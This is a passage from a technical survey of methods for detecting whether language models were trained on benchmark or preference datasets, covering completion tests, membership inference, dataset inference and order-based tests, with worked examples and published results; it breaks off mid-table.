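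### Detecting comparisons used in finetuning

Membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data, can detect preference data under favourable conditions. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, introduced a version called PREMIA, which requires a copy of the model from before the preference training or a similar model. For each response, it calculates how much more likely the response is under the trained model than under the earlier one. It then subtracts the result for the rejected response from the result for the preferred response:

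Δρ = (ratio for the preferred response) − (ratio for the rejected response)

For example, if training made the preferred response 1.5 times as likely and the rejected one 0.6 times as likely, Δρ is 0.9. A comparison the model had not trained on might have ratios of 1.1 and 0.9, so Δρ would be 0.2.

Feng and colleagues finetuned models on two preference datasets and tested whether PREMIA could distinguish the training comparisons from others. One dataset comes from Stack Exchange and labels the answer with more votes as preferred, much as SHP does. The other is based on IMDB film reviews and labels positive text as preferred. The table gives the ROC AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

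| Model | Training method | Stack Exchange | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B | PPO | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| GPT-2 | DPO | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| GPT-2 | PPO | 0.52 | 0.55 |

DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the language model directly on the comparisons. With PPO (proximal policy optimization), a separate reward model learns from the comparisons, and the language model then learns from the reward model's scores. The test could hardly detect the comparisons in the PPO-trained language model, probably because that model never trained on them directly.

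The kind of preference also mattered. Mistral 7B learned to choose the positive IMDB text with over 90% accuracy within the first fifth of a pass through the data. It could apply this simple rule to new comparisons too, so the ones it had trained on hardly stood out. A chance-level result therefore does not show that a model was never trained on a dataset.

All of these results concern finetuning. For the Llama 3.1 Instruct student, researchers could test for HH-RLHF in the later training by using Meta's public pretrained model as the earlier copy. But that test could not detect HH-RLHF comparisons in the pretraining data, because both models were trained on that data.

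### Why the weak result does not settle the question

Students did worse on private comparisons than on public language datasets, as we would expect if they had remembered the answers to the public ones. But Burns and colleagues did not vary exposure to the data while keeping the task the same, and they list the difference as an open question.

Preference labels are also less reliable than the answers to most science questions. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) identifies incorrect and ambiguous comparisons as an obstacle to training reward models. In Tao and Li's study, when the weak model disagreed with the human label on HH-RLHF, it chose the better response nearly half the time, by their measure of quality.

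Random mistakes in the test labels alone would not explain the low recovery. If the supervisor, student and ceiling score 70%, 75% and 90%, the student recovers 25% of the gap. Flipping 10% of the test labels at random would change the scores to 66%, 70% and 82%, and the student would still recover 25%.

However, consistent preferences peculiar to the labelers could lower the result. For example, a ceiling model trained on their labels could learn that they favour long replies. A student would have trouble learning this from a supervisor that had barely learned it, whether or not the student's pretraining corpus contained benchmark answers.

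The training procedures also differed. On the language datasets, Burns and colleagues stopped training early, based on a separate set of weak labels. They didn't do this for the ChatGPT comparisons, where students with much weaker supervisors began to copy their supervisors' mistakes before finishing one pass through the data. Stopping when accuracy on the true labels peaked raised the recovered share of the performance gap by about 5 percentage points, though this would be cheating in a real application.

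With this ideal stopping point and the extra training on unlabelled text, students recovered roughly 30% to 40% of the gap, competitive with the results on the language and chess tasks. The students still hadn't trained on the human labels, so lack of exposure to the answers cannot be the only reason they originally recovered 10%.

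## Completion tests

A model that has memorized a dataset can sometimes reproduce it. Researchers who cannot search a model's pretraining corpus use this to look for contamination. They give the model part of a dataset item, or just the dataset's name, and check whether it reproduces the missing text.

The papers that introduced the best-known completion tests report no results for SciQ or CosmosQA, and only one covers BoolQ. On OpenbookQA, the nearest substitute, models rarely supplied the missing answer option. This is weak evidence that they had not seen the dataset, because models can fail these tests even on items researchers deliberately trained them on.

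### Asking for the first items

The simplest test is to ask the model for the dataset by name. In *Did ChatGPT cheat on your test?*, Sainz, Campos and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the first items of a named split in a given format. They started with CoNLL-03, a set of news sentences with the names of people, places and organizations labelled by annotators. ChatGPT reproduced the first training sentence, "EU rejects German call to boycott British lamb", with all its labels. It also reproduced items from the other splits, including annotation mistakes such as China labelled as a person. A model is unlikely to make the same mistakes independently, so their presence in the output is good evidence of answer exposure.

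The researchers called a split "contaminated" if ChatGPT produced its text and labels, "suspicious" if it produced only characteristic details such as the file format, and "clean" otherwise. HiTZ's *LM Contamination Index*, a public database from the same research centre, also uses these categories. In the index, "clean" means only that nobody has found evidence of contamination.

Sainz and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT's training data included many of the datasets they tested. Their summary table covers nine datasets, including BoolQ. It gives a verdict for each split, not a match rate, so even a verdict of "contaminated" would not show how much of BoolQ ChatGPT could reproduce.

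A model's reproducing the first item is also weak evidence that it saw the others, because tutorials often quote the first few items of a dataset. Sainz and colleagues searched ROOTS, the training corpus of the open model BLOOM, and found only the first sentence of CoNLL-03 and its labels. A model trained on ROOTS could pass this test without having seen any other item in the dataset.

The test was uninformative for GPT-4. In *Time Travel in LLMs*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) tried it on 14 splits of seven datasets, and it labeled every split suspicious. They think safety filters that stop the model from reproducing copyrighted text probably caused this.

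### Guided completion

Golchin and Surdeanu's own method, guided completion, gives the model the beginning of an item as well as the dataset's name. Suppose that SciQ contained the question "Lichens that grow flat against bare rock, like a coat of paint, are known by what name?", with the answer "crustose". The test would work like this:

1. Show the model "Lichens that grow flat against bare rock," and the answer. Tell it that the question comes from SciQ's training split, and ask it to finish the question exactly as it appears there.
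2. Show it the same text without naming SciQ, and ask it to finish the question.
3. Score both continuations by their overlap with the real one.
4. Repeat this for ten items, and check whether the average score is significantly higher when the prompt names the dataset.

One of their measures of overlap is ROUGE-L, which in its usual form is:

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

Here m and n are the numbers of words in the two texts, and L is the number of words in the longest sequence that both contain in the same order, allowing gaps. These are some possible results for the invented question:

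| Prompt | Continuation | Shared words (L) | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ named | "like a coat of paint, are known by what name?" | 10 | 1.00 |
| SciQ named | "are called what type of lichen?" | 2 | 0.25 |
| SciQ not named | "are an example of what kind of growth?" | 2 | 0.22 |

The first continuation is strong evidence of exposure, because nothing about lichens requires a comparison with paint. The second is a sensible question that the model could have made up, and its score is barely higher than the score without the dataset's name.

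Golchin and Surdeanu got better results by having GPT-4 judge the continuations. They counted a split as contaminated if at least one of the ten continuations was an exact match or at least two were near-exact. The results agreed with two human experts on all 14 splits when the model being tested was GPT-4, and on 13 of 14 when it was GPT-3.5. Because the experts judged the same continuations by the same rule, this agreement shows that GPT-4 can recognize a match but doesn't show that the test correctly identifies training data.

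A model can produce some exact matches without having memorized the item. In an example from WNLI, a dataset about what pronouns refer to, the first sentence describes a dog chasing a cat up a tree and ends "It waited at the top." GPT-4 correctly supplied the second sentence, "The cat waited at the top." A model could infer this sentence from the first one and the usual format of WNLI items.

Comparing the two prompts can also miss memorization. A model that had memorized the lichen question well enough to finish it from a prompt that doesn't mention SciQ would score 1.00 both times, so the difference would be zero.

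### The contamination quiz

*Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) tests recognition rather than completion. GPT-4 rewrites an item several times, replacing some words with synonyms. The model being tested then has to pick the original from five options, which also include three rewritten versions and "none of these".

Models tend to favour certain answer positions, so the researchers first give a quiz whose options are all rewritten versions. They then put the originals in positions that the model rarely chose. On the training split of AG News, a set of news articles, GPT-4 never chose B, C or D in the first quiz of 100 questions. With the originals in position B, it chose B 88 times.

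The highest score from any of these positions is the upper estimate of contamination. The lower estimate corrects for chance:

lower estimate = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of originals the model picked, and c is how often it chose that position when no original was there. If p is 87% and c is 8%, the lower estimate is 85.9%.

To check the quiz, the researchers finetuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 items from each of two datasets too new for either model to have seen before. They then tested samples of 100 items. The table gives the percentage of items each test detected, using the quiz's upper estimates.

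| Model and dataset | All seen: completion | All seen: quiz | Half seen: quiz | None seen: quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MeetingBank | 1 | 87 | 49 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5, AuTexTification | 1 | 70 | 48 | 5 |
| Llama 2, MeetingBank | 1 | 85 | 48 | 2 |
| Llama 2, AuTexTification | 0 | 74 | 47 | 2 |

The quiz detected far more than guided completion. But its estimates for the half-seen samples are close to 50% partly because missed items and false positives cancelled out. On AuTexTification, the published precision and recall imply that GPT-3.5 picked the originals of 35 of the 50 items it had seen and 13 of the 50 it had not. The quiz is better at estimating how much of a split a model has seen than at identifying which items it has seen.

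On seven datasets where the true level of exposure was unknown, the quiz's upper estimates for GPT-4 ranged from 51% to 95%, while guided completion never found more than 15%. GPT-4 may sometimes have picked the original because it read more naturally than the rewritten versions. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 rarely did this with unseen items, but that control test did not include GPT-4.

*Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) uses the quiz and reports negligible contamination of a new medical dataset, but cautions that naming a dataset in the prompt may help less when the dataset is not well known.

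### Guessing a masked option

In *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) hid one of the wrong answers to a multiple-choice question and asked the model to fill it in. A question has many possible wrong answers, so producing the exact one suggests the model memorized it. The researchers excluded questions with very similar options, and also yes/no questions, which means the test doesn't cover BoolQ.

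OpenbookQA is the closest substitute for SciQ in these results. HellaSwag and PIQA are also among the 22 datasets in the original weak-to-strong study, but MMLU is not. The table shows how often each model reproduced the hidden option exactly, as a percentage of the questions left after filtering.

| Dataset | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenbookQA | 1 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
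| HellaSwag | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| PIQA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MMLU | 52 | 57 | 0 | 1 |

The MMLU results for ChatGPT and GPT-4 are hard to explain unless the models had already seen the benchmark. One question asked which of four options is not a nonstate threat to the United States, and ChatGPT correctly filled in the hidden option, "Drug traffickers".

Xu and colleagues found some of OpenbookQA's questions in every open corpus they searched, so the low rates on OpenbookQA don't show that the models' corpora lacked it. A page may also quote a question without its wrong options, and a model could not have memorized those options from that page.

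Deng and colleagues also finetuned ChatGPT on MMLU's test set, and it then guessed nearly 100% of the hidden options. So the completion test can detect heavy, recent exposure, but a few copies of a question in a pretraining corpus would leave a much weaker trace.

A model could guess some SciQ answer options correctly without having memorized them. For example, if the right answer is "oxygen", "nitrogen" is an obvious wrong option. New questions can show how often models guess correctly without exposure. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 correctly guessed far fewer options on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. This comparison is fair only if the options in both sets are equally predictable.

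A looser scoring rule makes lucky guesses more likely. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) applied one to 513 MMLU questions and six models. The rule flags a question if the model's guess shares at least half of its tokens with the hidden option, or if the model restores a single word hidden from the question. "Carbon monoxide" could therefore count as a match for "carbon dioxide". A model could also restore "absorb" in a question about which gas plants absorb, just by understanding the sentence.

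### What a match shows

Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, likewise separate exposure to a dataset's original text from exposure to its labels. In a completion test, the level of exposure depends on what the model produces:

| What the model produces | What it shows |
|---|---|
| A BoolQ passage, word for word | source-text exposure |
| BoolQ's exact wording of several questions, given only the passages | question exposure |
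| The correct yes or no to a BoolQ question | nothing |
| The rest of a SciQ question, given the opening and the answer | question exposure |
| A SciQ question's wrong options in their original order, with the correct answer marked | answer exposure |
| A CosmosQA blog passage, word for word | source-text exposure |
| All of a CosmosQA question's options, word for word, with the correct one marked | answer exposure |

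A model's completion might match a single BoolQ question by coincidence, because the questions are short and began as Google searches. A correct yes or no does not show that the model saw BoolQ in pretraining, because the model can guess the answer or find it in the passage. Repeating BoolQ's annotation mistakes would be stronger evidence, provided the model rarely made such mistakes on similar new questions.

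Neither guided completion nor the quiz can show by itself that a model saw the labels during pretraining, because guided completion supplies the label in the prompt and the quiz attaches the same label to every version of the item.

### Why a failed test shows little

OpenAI has disclosed that GPT-4's training data included GSM8K's training split. Golchin and Surdeanu take this to mean nearly all of the split. In a sample of 100 items, guided completion detected only 2%, while the quiz detected 79%. At guided completion's rate, a test of ten items would find nothing about 82% of the time.

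A model may retain useful information about an item without being able to reproduce it. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) reports signs of contamination in data tables that models could not reproduce verbatim. A student model in a weak-to-strong experiment could likewise benefit from having retained that a question's answer is "crustose", even if it could not reproduce the question's wording. Sainz and colleagues leave open whether a model that cannot reproduce a benchmark gains any advantage from having seen it.

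Post-training and output filters can also affect the test. A chat model may have learned to refuse requests for copyrighted text, or its provider may block such text. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes models that researchers deliberately finetuned on benchmark items and then trained further with reinforcement learning. On these models, a verbatim-completion test had an average ROC AUC of about 0.55, barely better than chance.

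### Base models and chat models

The student models in Burns et al. were base (pretrained-only) models, but outsiders have mostly tested the chat versions of GPT-4. A chat model could fail a completion test because of its later training, or pass because of items it saw only during that training.

The base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen have no refusal training and can run without an output filter. But base models continue text instead of following instructions, so a quiz or a request to fill in a hidden option may not work on them. Deng and colleagues found that most of the other open models they tried gave the correct answer to the question, whatever the instructions were.

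A more natural test for a base model is to show it several consecutive dataset records and check whether it produces the next one. Sainz and colleagues propose measuring contamination as the share of items that a model can generate this way. A model that had seen the records in a different order or format could still fail the test.

### Comparing predictions with and without context

Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, developed a memorization test that does not require a model to reproduce whole passages. They give the model the beginning of a text and check whether it predicts the next token correctly, then repeat the check with excerpts from three similar texts in the same dataset placed in front. The excerpts usually help the model predict unfamiliar text but tend to interfere with its recall of memorized text.

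score = (correct predictions that the excerpts spoiled) / (predictions that the excerpts either spoiled or corrected)

The small model Pythia-410M scored 0.85 on a patent from its training data (11 predictions spoiled, 2 corrected) and 0.09 on a 2025 patent (1 spoiled, 10 corrected).

The excerpts affect only about 10% of positions in a text, so the test checks 16 positions that are likely to be informative. Auditing 100 texts takes at most 3,200 queries. Across 11 base models with known training data, the method distinguished seen datasets from unseen ones with an average ROC AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.73 for verbatim completion. For OLMo-7B, which Yao and colleagues used as a weak-to-strong student, the figures were 0.91 and 0.54. Most of the signal remained after later finetuning.

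These results may not apply to BoolQ or SciQ. The seen datasets included large sections of The Pile, such as patents and code, whereas a benchmark might appear in a corpus only a few times. A ten-word BoolQ question also has fewer than 16 positions to check, and adding the passage would mainly test whether the model had seen Wikipedia. The unseen texts were all newer than the seen ones, so differences in style or subject may have made the two groups easier to tell apart.

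The method worked poorly on the five commercial models that Lau and colleagues tested. MMLU scored no higher than texts from 2026 on any of them. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually replied to the text instead of continuing it, and gave the correct next token at only about 1% of positions. The other three, from DeepSeek and Moonshot, showed no clear difference between older datasets and the 2026 texts. Lau and colleagues suggest that strong models already predict familiar text so well that context makes very little difference.

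The method is better suited to students like Llama 3 8B, whose base version is public. Lau and colleagues have released their code, so researchers could try it on SciQ's questions and compare the results with those for science questions written after the model's pretraining.

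## Membership-inference tests

Membership-inference tests use the probabilities that a model assigns to a text, which are usually a little higher if the text was in the model's training data. They are meant to detect weaker traces than completion tests, which can detect only what a model can write out.

Most membership-inference tests do barely better than chance on ordinary pretraining text. The most rigorous test applied to BoolQ found no sign that several public models had trained on it, but the test would probably have missed a single copy of the dataset in the pretraining data. The main studies don't cover SciQ or CosmosQA.

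### Loss and Min-K%

A language model gives each token of a text a probability, based on the tokens before it. The simplest test, the loss test, averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities over all N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

A low loss means the model predicted the text well, which is taken as evidence that it was trained on that text. But a model also predicts simple or formulaic text well without having seen it.

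Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed using only the least likely tokens. They reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few words that the model considers very unlikely, and that a text from the training data contains fewer of them. Their test, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities:

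Min-K% = (1/E) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens), over the E least likely tokens

The test used k = 20, which had worked best in a trial. If each word counts as one token, the invented sentence "The keeper left the lighthouse in 1988 with two geese" has ten tokens, so Min-20% uses two of them. The table gives invented probabilities, with natural logarithms in brackets, for a model that has not seen the sentence and one that has.

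| Words | Sentence not seen | Sentence seen |
|---|---|---|
| "the" (second occurrence) | 0.5 (−0.69) | 0.5 (−0.69) |
| "The", "lighthouse", "in" | 0.2 each (−1.61) | 0.2 each (−1.61) |
| "keeper", "left", "with", "two" | 0.1 each (−2.30) | 0.1 each (−2.30) |
| "1988" | 0.01 (−4.61) | 0.05 (−3.00) |
| "geese" | 0.001 (−6.91) | 0.02 (−3.91) |
| **Loss** | 2.62 | 2.16 |
| **Min-20%** | −5.76 | −3.45 |

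Training changed the loss by only 0.46, because eight of the ten words were just as predictable as before. It changed the Min-20% score by 2.30, because that score depends only on "1988" and "geese".

Researchers call texts from the training data members and other texts non-members. They usually measure a test's success by its AUC, called ROC AUC in earlier results. The AUC is the probability that the test scores a randomly chosen member as more likely to be from the training data than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.58 means that the test ranks 58 out of 100 such pairs correctly on average, compared with 50 for guessing.

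### Detecting BoolQ after deliberate exposure

Shi and colleagues tried Min-K% on BoolQ. They inserted 200 BoolQ examples, along with examples from three other datasets, at random places in text from the RedPajama corpus. They trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's first LLaMA model on the resulting 27 million tokens, and tested whether Min-K% could distinguish the 200 BoolQ examples from 200 others they had held back. The AUC was 0.91, against 0.89 for the loss test. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, Min-K% had an AUC of 0.80.

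A model can retain a detectable trace of BoolQ examples, but the researchers added them at the end of training, in a tiny amount of text compared with a pretraining corpus. The result also depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model. At a tenth of the original rate, the AUC for BoolQ fell to 0.64.

A low loss on a whole BoolQ item might show only that the model was trained on Wikipedia, the source of BoolQ's passages. An auditor could instead put the passage in the prompt and measure the loss on the question alone, but the question is short, and Shi and colleagues found that short texts were harder to detect than long ones.

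### Members and non-members from the same source

To measure how well such tests work on pretraining data, researchers need non-members that resemble the members. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, took members from the training split of The Pile and non-members from its test split, which the Pythia models did not train on. They cut each text to at most 200 words.

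The loss test and Min-K% were compared with three other tests. The reference test subtracts the text's loss under a second model, to allow for how hard the text is to predict. The compression test divides the loss by the text's compressed size. The neighbourhood test compares the loss on the text with the loss on slightly altered versions. The table gives the tests' AUCs on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, which was trained on a deduplicated version of The Pile. In the last column, the non-members are Wikipedia articles from August 2023 or later, more than three years newer than the members.

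| Test | All of The Pile | Wikipedia, same period | Wikipedia, newer non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.513 | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Min-K% | 0.521 | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| Reference | 0.558 | 0.579 | 0.796 |
| Compression | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.607 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.511 | 0.520 | 0.626 |

With properly matched texts, all five tests performed close to chance. The main exception was code from GitHub, where the best AUC for this model was 0.69. The tests worked slightly better on larger models.

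Duan and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor results. First, developers usually train on a very large corpus about once, so any one text leaves little trace. In models that had trained on the same data several times, the AUC rose with the number of passes. Second, non-members share a lot of text with members. In the Wikipedia part of The Pile, on average more than 30% of the seven-word runs in a non-member also occurred in the training data.

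A model may also have learned from a slightly different version of the text an auditor checks. When Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in member texts with similar ones, the loss and reference tests flagged only 2.3% to 8.2% of the altered texts as members, at a threshold that flagged 10% of true non-members. A reworded SciQ question in the pretraining corpus would therefore be very hard to detect by testing the original wording.

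Stronger tests work somewhat better but require far more computation. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) scaled up one of the strongest known methods, which involved training many reference models on more than 20 billion tokens from C4. The test could succeed on pretrained models of up to a billion parameters, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Nobody outside Meta could do the same for Llama 3, because it would require similar training data and enough computing power to train many such models.

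### Tests that never query the model

The last column of the Wikipedia results shows that a test can easily seem more accurate than it is. Newer articles mention new people, events and products, so a model predicts them less well than older articles, even older ones it has not seen. Shi and colleagues' benchmark, WikiMIA, has this problem because its members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 and its non-members are pages from 2023 or later. Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.72 on WikiMIA.

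*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) examined eight such benchmarks, including WikiMIA, using "blind" tests that look at the text but never query the model. One test labels a text a member if it contains no date later than 2022. Another is a simple classifier trained on which words appear in members and non-members.

The blind tests beat the best published results on all eight benchmarks. On WikiMIA, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the non-members, the best published test found 43.2% of the members, the blind test that reads dates found 52.3%, and the word classifier found 94.7%.

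Even a one-month gap in publication dates distorted one benchmark, which compared scientific papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4" or a term connected with a conference deadline that month. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the non-members, a blind test based on individual words found 2.7% of the members, compared with 2.5% for the best test with access to the model.

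These results show that the benchmarks could not distinguish memorization from differences in the texts, though the published tests may still have detected some memorization. Researchers still use WikiMIA. Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, introduced a test that adjusts the loss for how uncertain the model was about each token. Its average AUC on WikiMIA was 0.70, and at the 5% threshold it found 22% of the members, far fewer than Das and colleagues' word classifier found. Ke and colleagues also used the better-matched benchmark from Duan and colleagues.

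An auditor who compared a model's loss on SciQ with its loss on science questions written after its pretraining would face the same difficulty. The newer questions might cover different topics and come from different writers or a language model. A lower loss on SciQ would be weak evidence that the model was trained on it unless a blind classifier, which has no access to the model, had failed to tell the two sets apart.

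### Matched data from OLMo 2

*OLMo-Detect* has the most careful matching of members and non-members so far. It uses texts from nine parts of the OLMo 2 models' public training data. Where possible, it matches members and non-members on date, text quality and vocabulary. It also excludes any non-member if 20% or more of its 13-token runs occur in the training data. A blind word classifier scored an average AUC of 0.50 on the resulting texts, so no obvious difference in wording remained.

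The researchers then ran 18 membership tests on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The simple compression test tied for the best average AUC, 0.68. When they deliberately mismatched the members and non-members, the AUCs of the tests that need no labelled examples changed by up to 0.42.

An AUC of 0.68 is well above what Duan and colleagues found on The Pile. The strict filter may explain part of the difference, because it selects non-members that are unlike anything in the training data. When Duan and colleagues applied a similar filter to Wikipedia, the loss test's AUC rose from 0.516 to 0.666.

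The compression test's average score was 0.59 on texts from the main part of pretraining and 0.78 on texts from the mid-training stage, which included questions from GSM8K. The researchers attribute the difference to the type of data rather than the training stage, because curated math data were much easier to detect than other kinds.

*OLMo-Detect* has no section for BoolQ, SciQ or CosmosQA. It also leaves out FLAN, the part of OLMo 2's training data most likely to contain labelled items from SciQ or CosmosQA, because the researchers could not find members of the right length.

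### Dataset inference

A test that barely works on one text may work on thousands of texts together. Dataset inference, which *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) introduced for language models, asks whether a model was trained on a whole dataset. It needs a suspect set, such as SciQ's training questions, and a comparison set of similar items that the model has definitely not seen. The auditor then follows these steps:

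1. Calculate several membership scores, such as loss and Min-K%, for every item in both sets.
2. Use half of the items to learn the combination of scores that best separates the two sets.
3. Apply this combination to the other half.
4. Run a t-test to check whether the suspect items look significantly more like training data than the comparison items do.

Suppose a single combined score has an AUC of 0.52 and is normally distributed in both sets. The average scores then differ by only about 0.07 standard deviations. With 1,000 test items in each set, the standard error of that difference is about 0.045 standard deviations, so z is about 1.6, which is weak evidence. With 10,000 items in each set, z is about 5, which is very strong evidence.

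The same calculation applies to differences unrelated to training. If the comparison questions are slightly harder to predict because someone else wrote them, a large enough sample will make that difference highly statistically significant too.

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested dataset inference and two related methods on 25 models, in cases where the training data was known. Only 201 of the 335 results were correct.

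Dataset inference gave the right answer in 28 of 32 cases on Pythia, with samples of 2,000 documents from each of four parts of The Pile. All four errors were failures to detect training on web pages.

The researchers then tested dataset inference on three benchmarks and three sizes of OLMo 2. The models had trained on GSM8K's training split but on neither split of DROP or MMLU. Dataset inference correctly classified GSM8K's training split as trained on and its test split as not trained on. But for every model, it also wrongly classified the training splits of DROP and MMLU as trained on. It was right for 12 of the 18 combinations of model and split, whereas always answering "not trained" would have been right for 15.

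Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the training and test splits of DROP and MMLU differ in difficulty or style. BoolQ's splits are known to differ, because all 3,000 of its items from Natural Questions are in the training split. An auditor who compared the two BoolQ splits could mistake that difference for evidence of training. If the pretraining corpus contained both splits, the auditor would probably miss the training, because it would have affected the model's results on both.

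The other two methods try to avoid the need for an unseen comparison set, but neither was reliable:

- Post-hoc dataset inference trains a small language model to write imitation items for comparison. With only 2,000 documents to learn from, the imitations were so poor that a classifier could usually spot them from the text alone. This method got 12 of the 32 Pythia cases right. Using imitations from a generator that had trained on nearly all of the relevant data raised this to 23.
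- CoDeC resembles the test from Lau and colleagues that compares predictions with and without context. It measures how often adding another item from the same dataset makes a model less confident. On Pythia it flagged every training split and every test split, so it got half of the cases right.

Zarzecki and colleagues also tested Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3, newer models from the same families as those in EleutherAI's replication. They used GSM8K, DROP and MMLU, not BoolQ, SciQ or CosmosQA. Dataset inference often suggested that the models had trained on these benchmarks, but the results for DROP and MMLU are weak evidence because the same method had wrongly flagged both for OLMo 2. It flagged GSM8K for the Llama and Qwen families but not for Google's Gemma 3.

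### How much contamination an audit could detect

A negative result can mean that a dataset is absent or that the audit was too weak to find it. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, worked out how to tell these apart. Their calculation starts with the efficacy of a test, which measures how far apart it places seen and unseen items:

e = |average score of seen items − average score of unseen items| / (standard deviation for unseen items)

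The smallest contaminated fraction of a dataset that an audit of m items can reliably detect is then approximately:

smallest fraction ≈ 2.49 / (e × √m)

"Reliably" here means an 80% chance of detection, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The formula assumes that the auditor accurately knows the average score of unseen items. The table applies it to SciQ's test split (1,000 questions) and training split (11,679 questions).

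| Efficacy | SciQ test split | SciQ training split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 (an AUC of about 0.52) | undetectable, even if the model saw every item | 33% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 4.6% |
| 1.0 | 7.9% | 2.3% |

If a membership test worked as badly on SciQ as the loss test did on The Pile, a model could have been trained on the entire test split without an audit detecting it. The true limits are probably worse than the formula suggests. Shihab and colleagues checked the formula in nine experiments, using the sample size that should have given an 80% chance of detection, and the actual chance was between 1% and 74%. They suspect that the approximation is inaccurate for small samples, so the error may be smaller for datasets as large as SciQ. They recommend simulating the audit in advance instead of relying on the formula.

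To see how the kind of exposure affects detection, they continued training Pythia-160M on text that included four copies each of 200 SQuAD items. They compared these items with 200 others, and compared the model with one given the same extra training without SQuAD. They repeated this with five random seeds. The table gives the average effect on the loss, in standard deviations.

| What the added text contained | Effect of exposure |
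|---|---|
| Exact question and answer | 1.01 |
| Paraphrase with the same answer | 0.70 |
| Question and answer with the words shuffled | 0.44 |
| Answer or explanation only | −0.01 |

The effect for exact copies is much larger than any Duan and colleagues measured on Wikipedia. But the model had just seen each item four times during brief extra training, which leaves a stronger trace than one copy in a pretraining corpus.

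The paraphrase result is more encouraging than the near-copy result from Duan and colleagues because it shows that repeated exposure to a reworded item can leave a trace when the auditor tests the original. The last row matters for SciQ because a student could learn the answer to a question from a text that doesn't contain the question, and this test would not detect that. However, the experiment used one small model and one dataset, and the model may have seen some of SQuAD beforehand.

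### Testing the order of the items

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that needs no comparison set. Most datasets contain separate items whose order has no meaning, so a model that has never seen the file should, on average, assign the published order no higher probability than a shuffled one. If the model assigns the published order a clearly higher probability, it has probably trained on a copy of the file.

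The simplest version of the test joins all the items into one long text and measures its probability under the model. It then does the same for m shuffled versions:

p = (number of shuffled versions more likely than the published one + 1) / (m + 1)

With 100 shuffled versions, the p-value cannot be lower than about 0.01, and reaching one in a billion would require about a billion versions. This form of the test also requires the published order to score higher than nearly every shuffled one, which may not happen if the model gives higher scores to certain arrangements, such as those with similar items next to each other.

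Oren and colleagues therefore split the dataset into r consecutive blocks, or shards, and shuffle the items only within each shard. Each shard i gets a score:

s(i) = log-probability of the published order − average log-probability of the shuffled orders

If the model has never seen the dataset, these scores should average zero. A one-sided t-test checks whether their average is significantly higher:

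t = (average of the shard scores) / (their standard deviation / √r)

For example, BoolQ's 3,270 validation questions would make 50 shards of about 65 questions each. If the published order of the first shard has a log-probability of −5,210 and its shuffled orders average −5,214, the shard's score is 4. If the 50 scores average 4, with a standard deviation of 10, t is about 2.8 and the p-value is about 0.003, so the shards together give strong evidence even though no single shard does.

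To check the method, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model from scratch on 20.2 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia. They mixed in ten test sets, including BoolQ, and repeated each between 1 and 100 times. The table gives p-values for seven of them. The other three, which were parts of MMLU repeated 50 or 100 times, also had p-values of effectively zero.

| Test set | Items | Copies | p-value |
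|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1,000 | 1 | 0.156 |
| HellaSwag | 1,000 | 1 | 0.478 |
| OpenbookQA | 500 | 1 | 0.462 |
| MNLI | 1,000 | 10 | 0.00000000002 |
| TruthfulQA | 1,000 | 10 | 0.0000000000003 |
| Natural Questions | 1,000 | 10 | effectively 0 |
| PIQA | 1,000 | 50 | effectively 0 |

The test detected every set with ten or more copies but missed all three with a single copy, including BoolQ. In a further experiment with one to seven copies, it began to detect some sets at two, and the researchers put the threshold at around four.

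They then applied the test to public models. The BoolQ file they used has 3,270 items, the same number as the validation split. BioMedLM was trained only on medical literature, so it served as a check for false alarms.

| Dataset | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Pythia 1.4B | GPT-2 XL | BioMedLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
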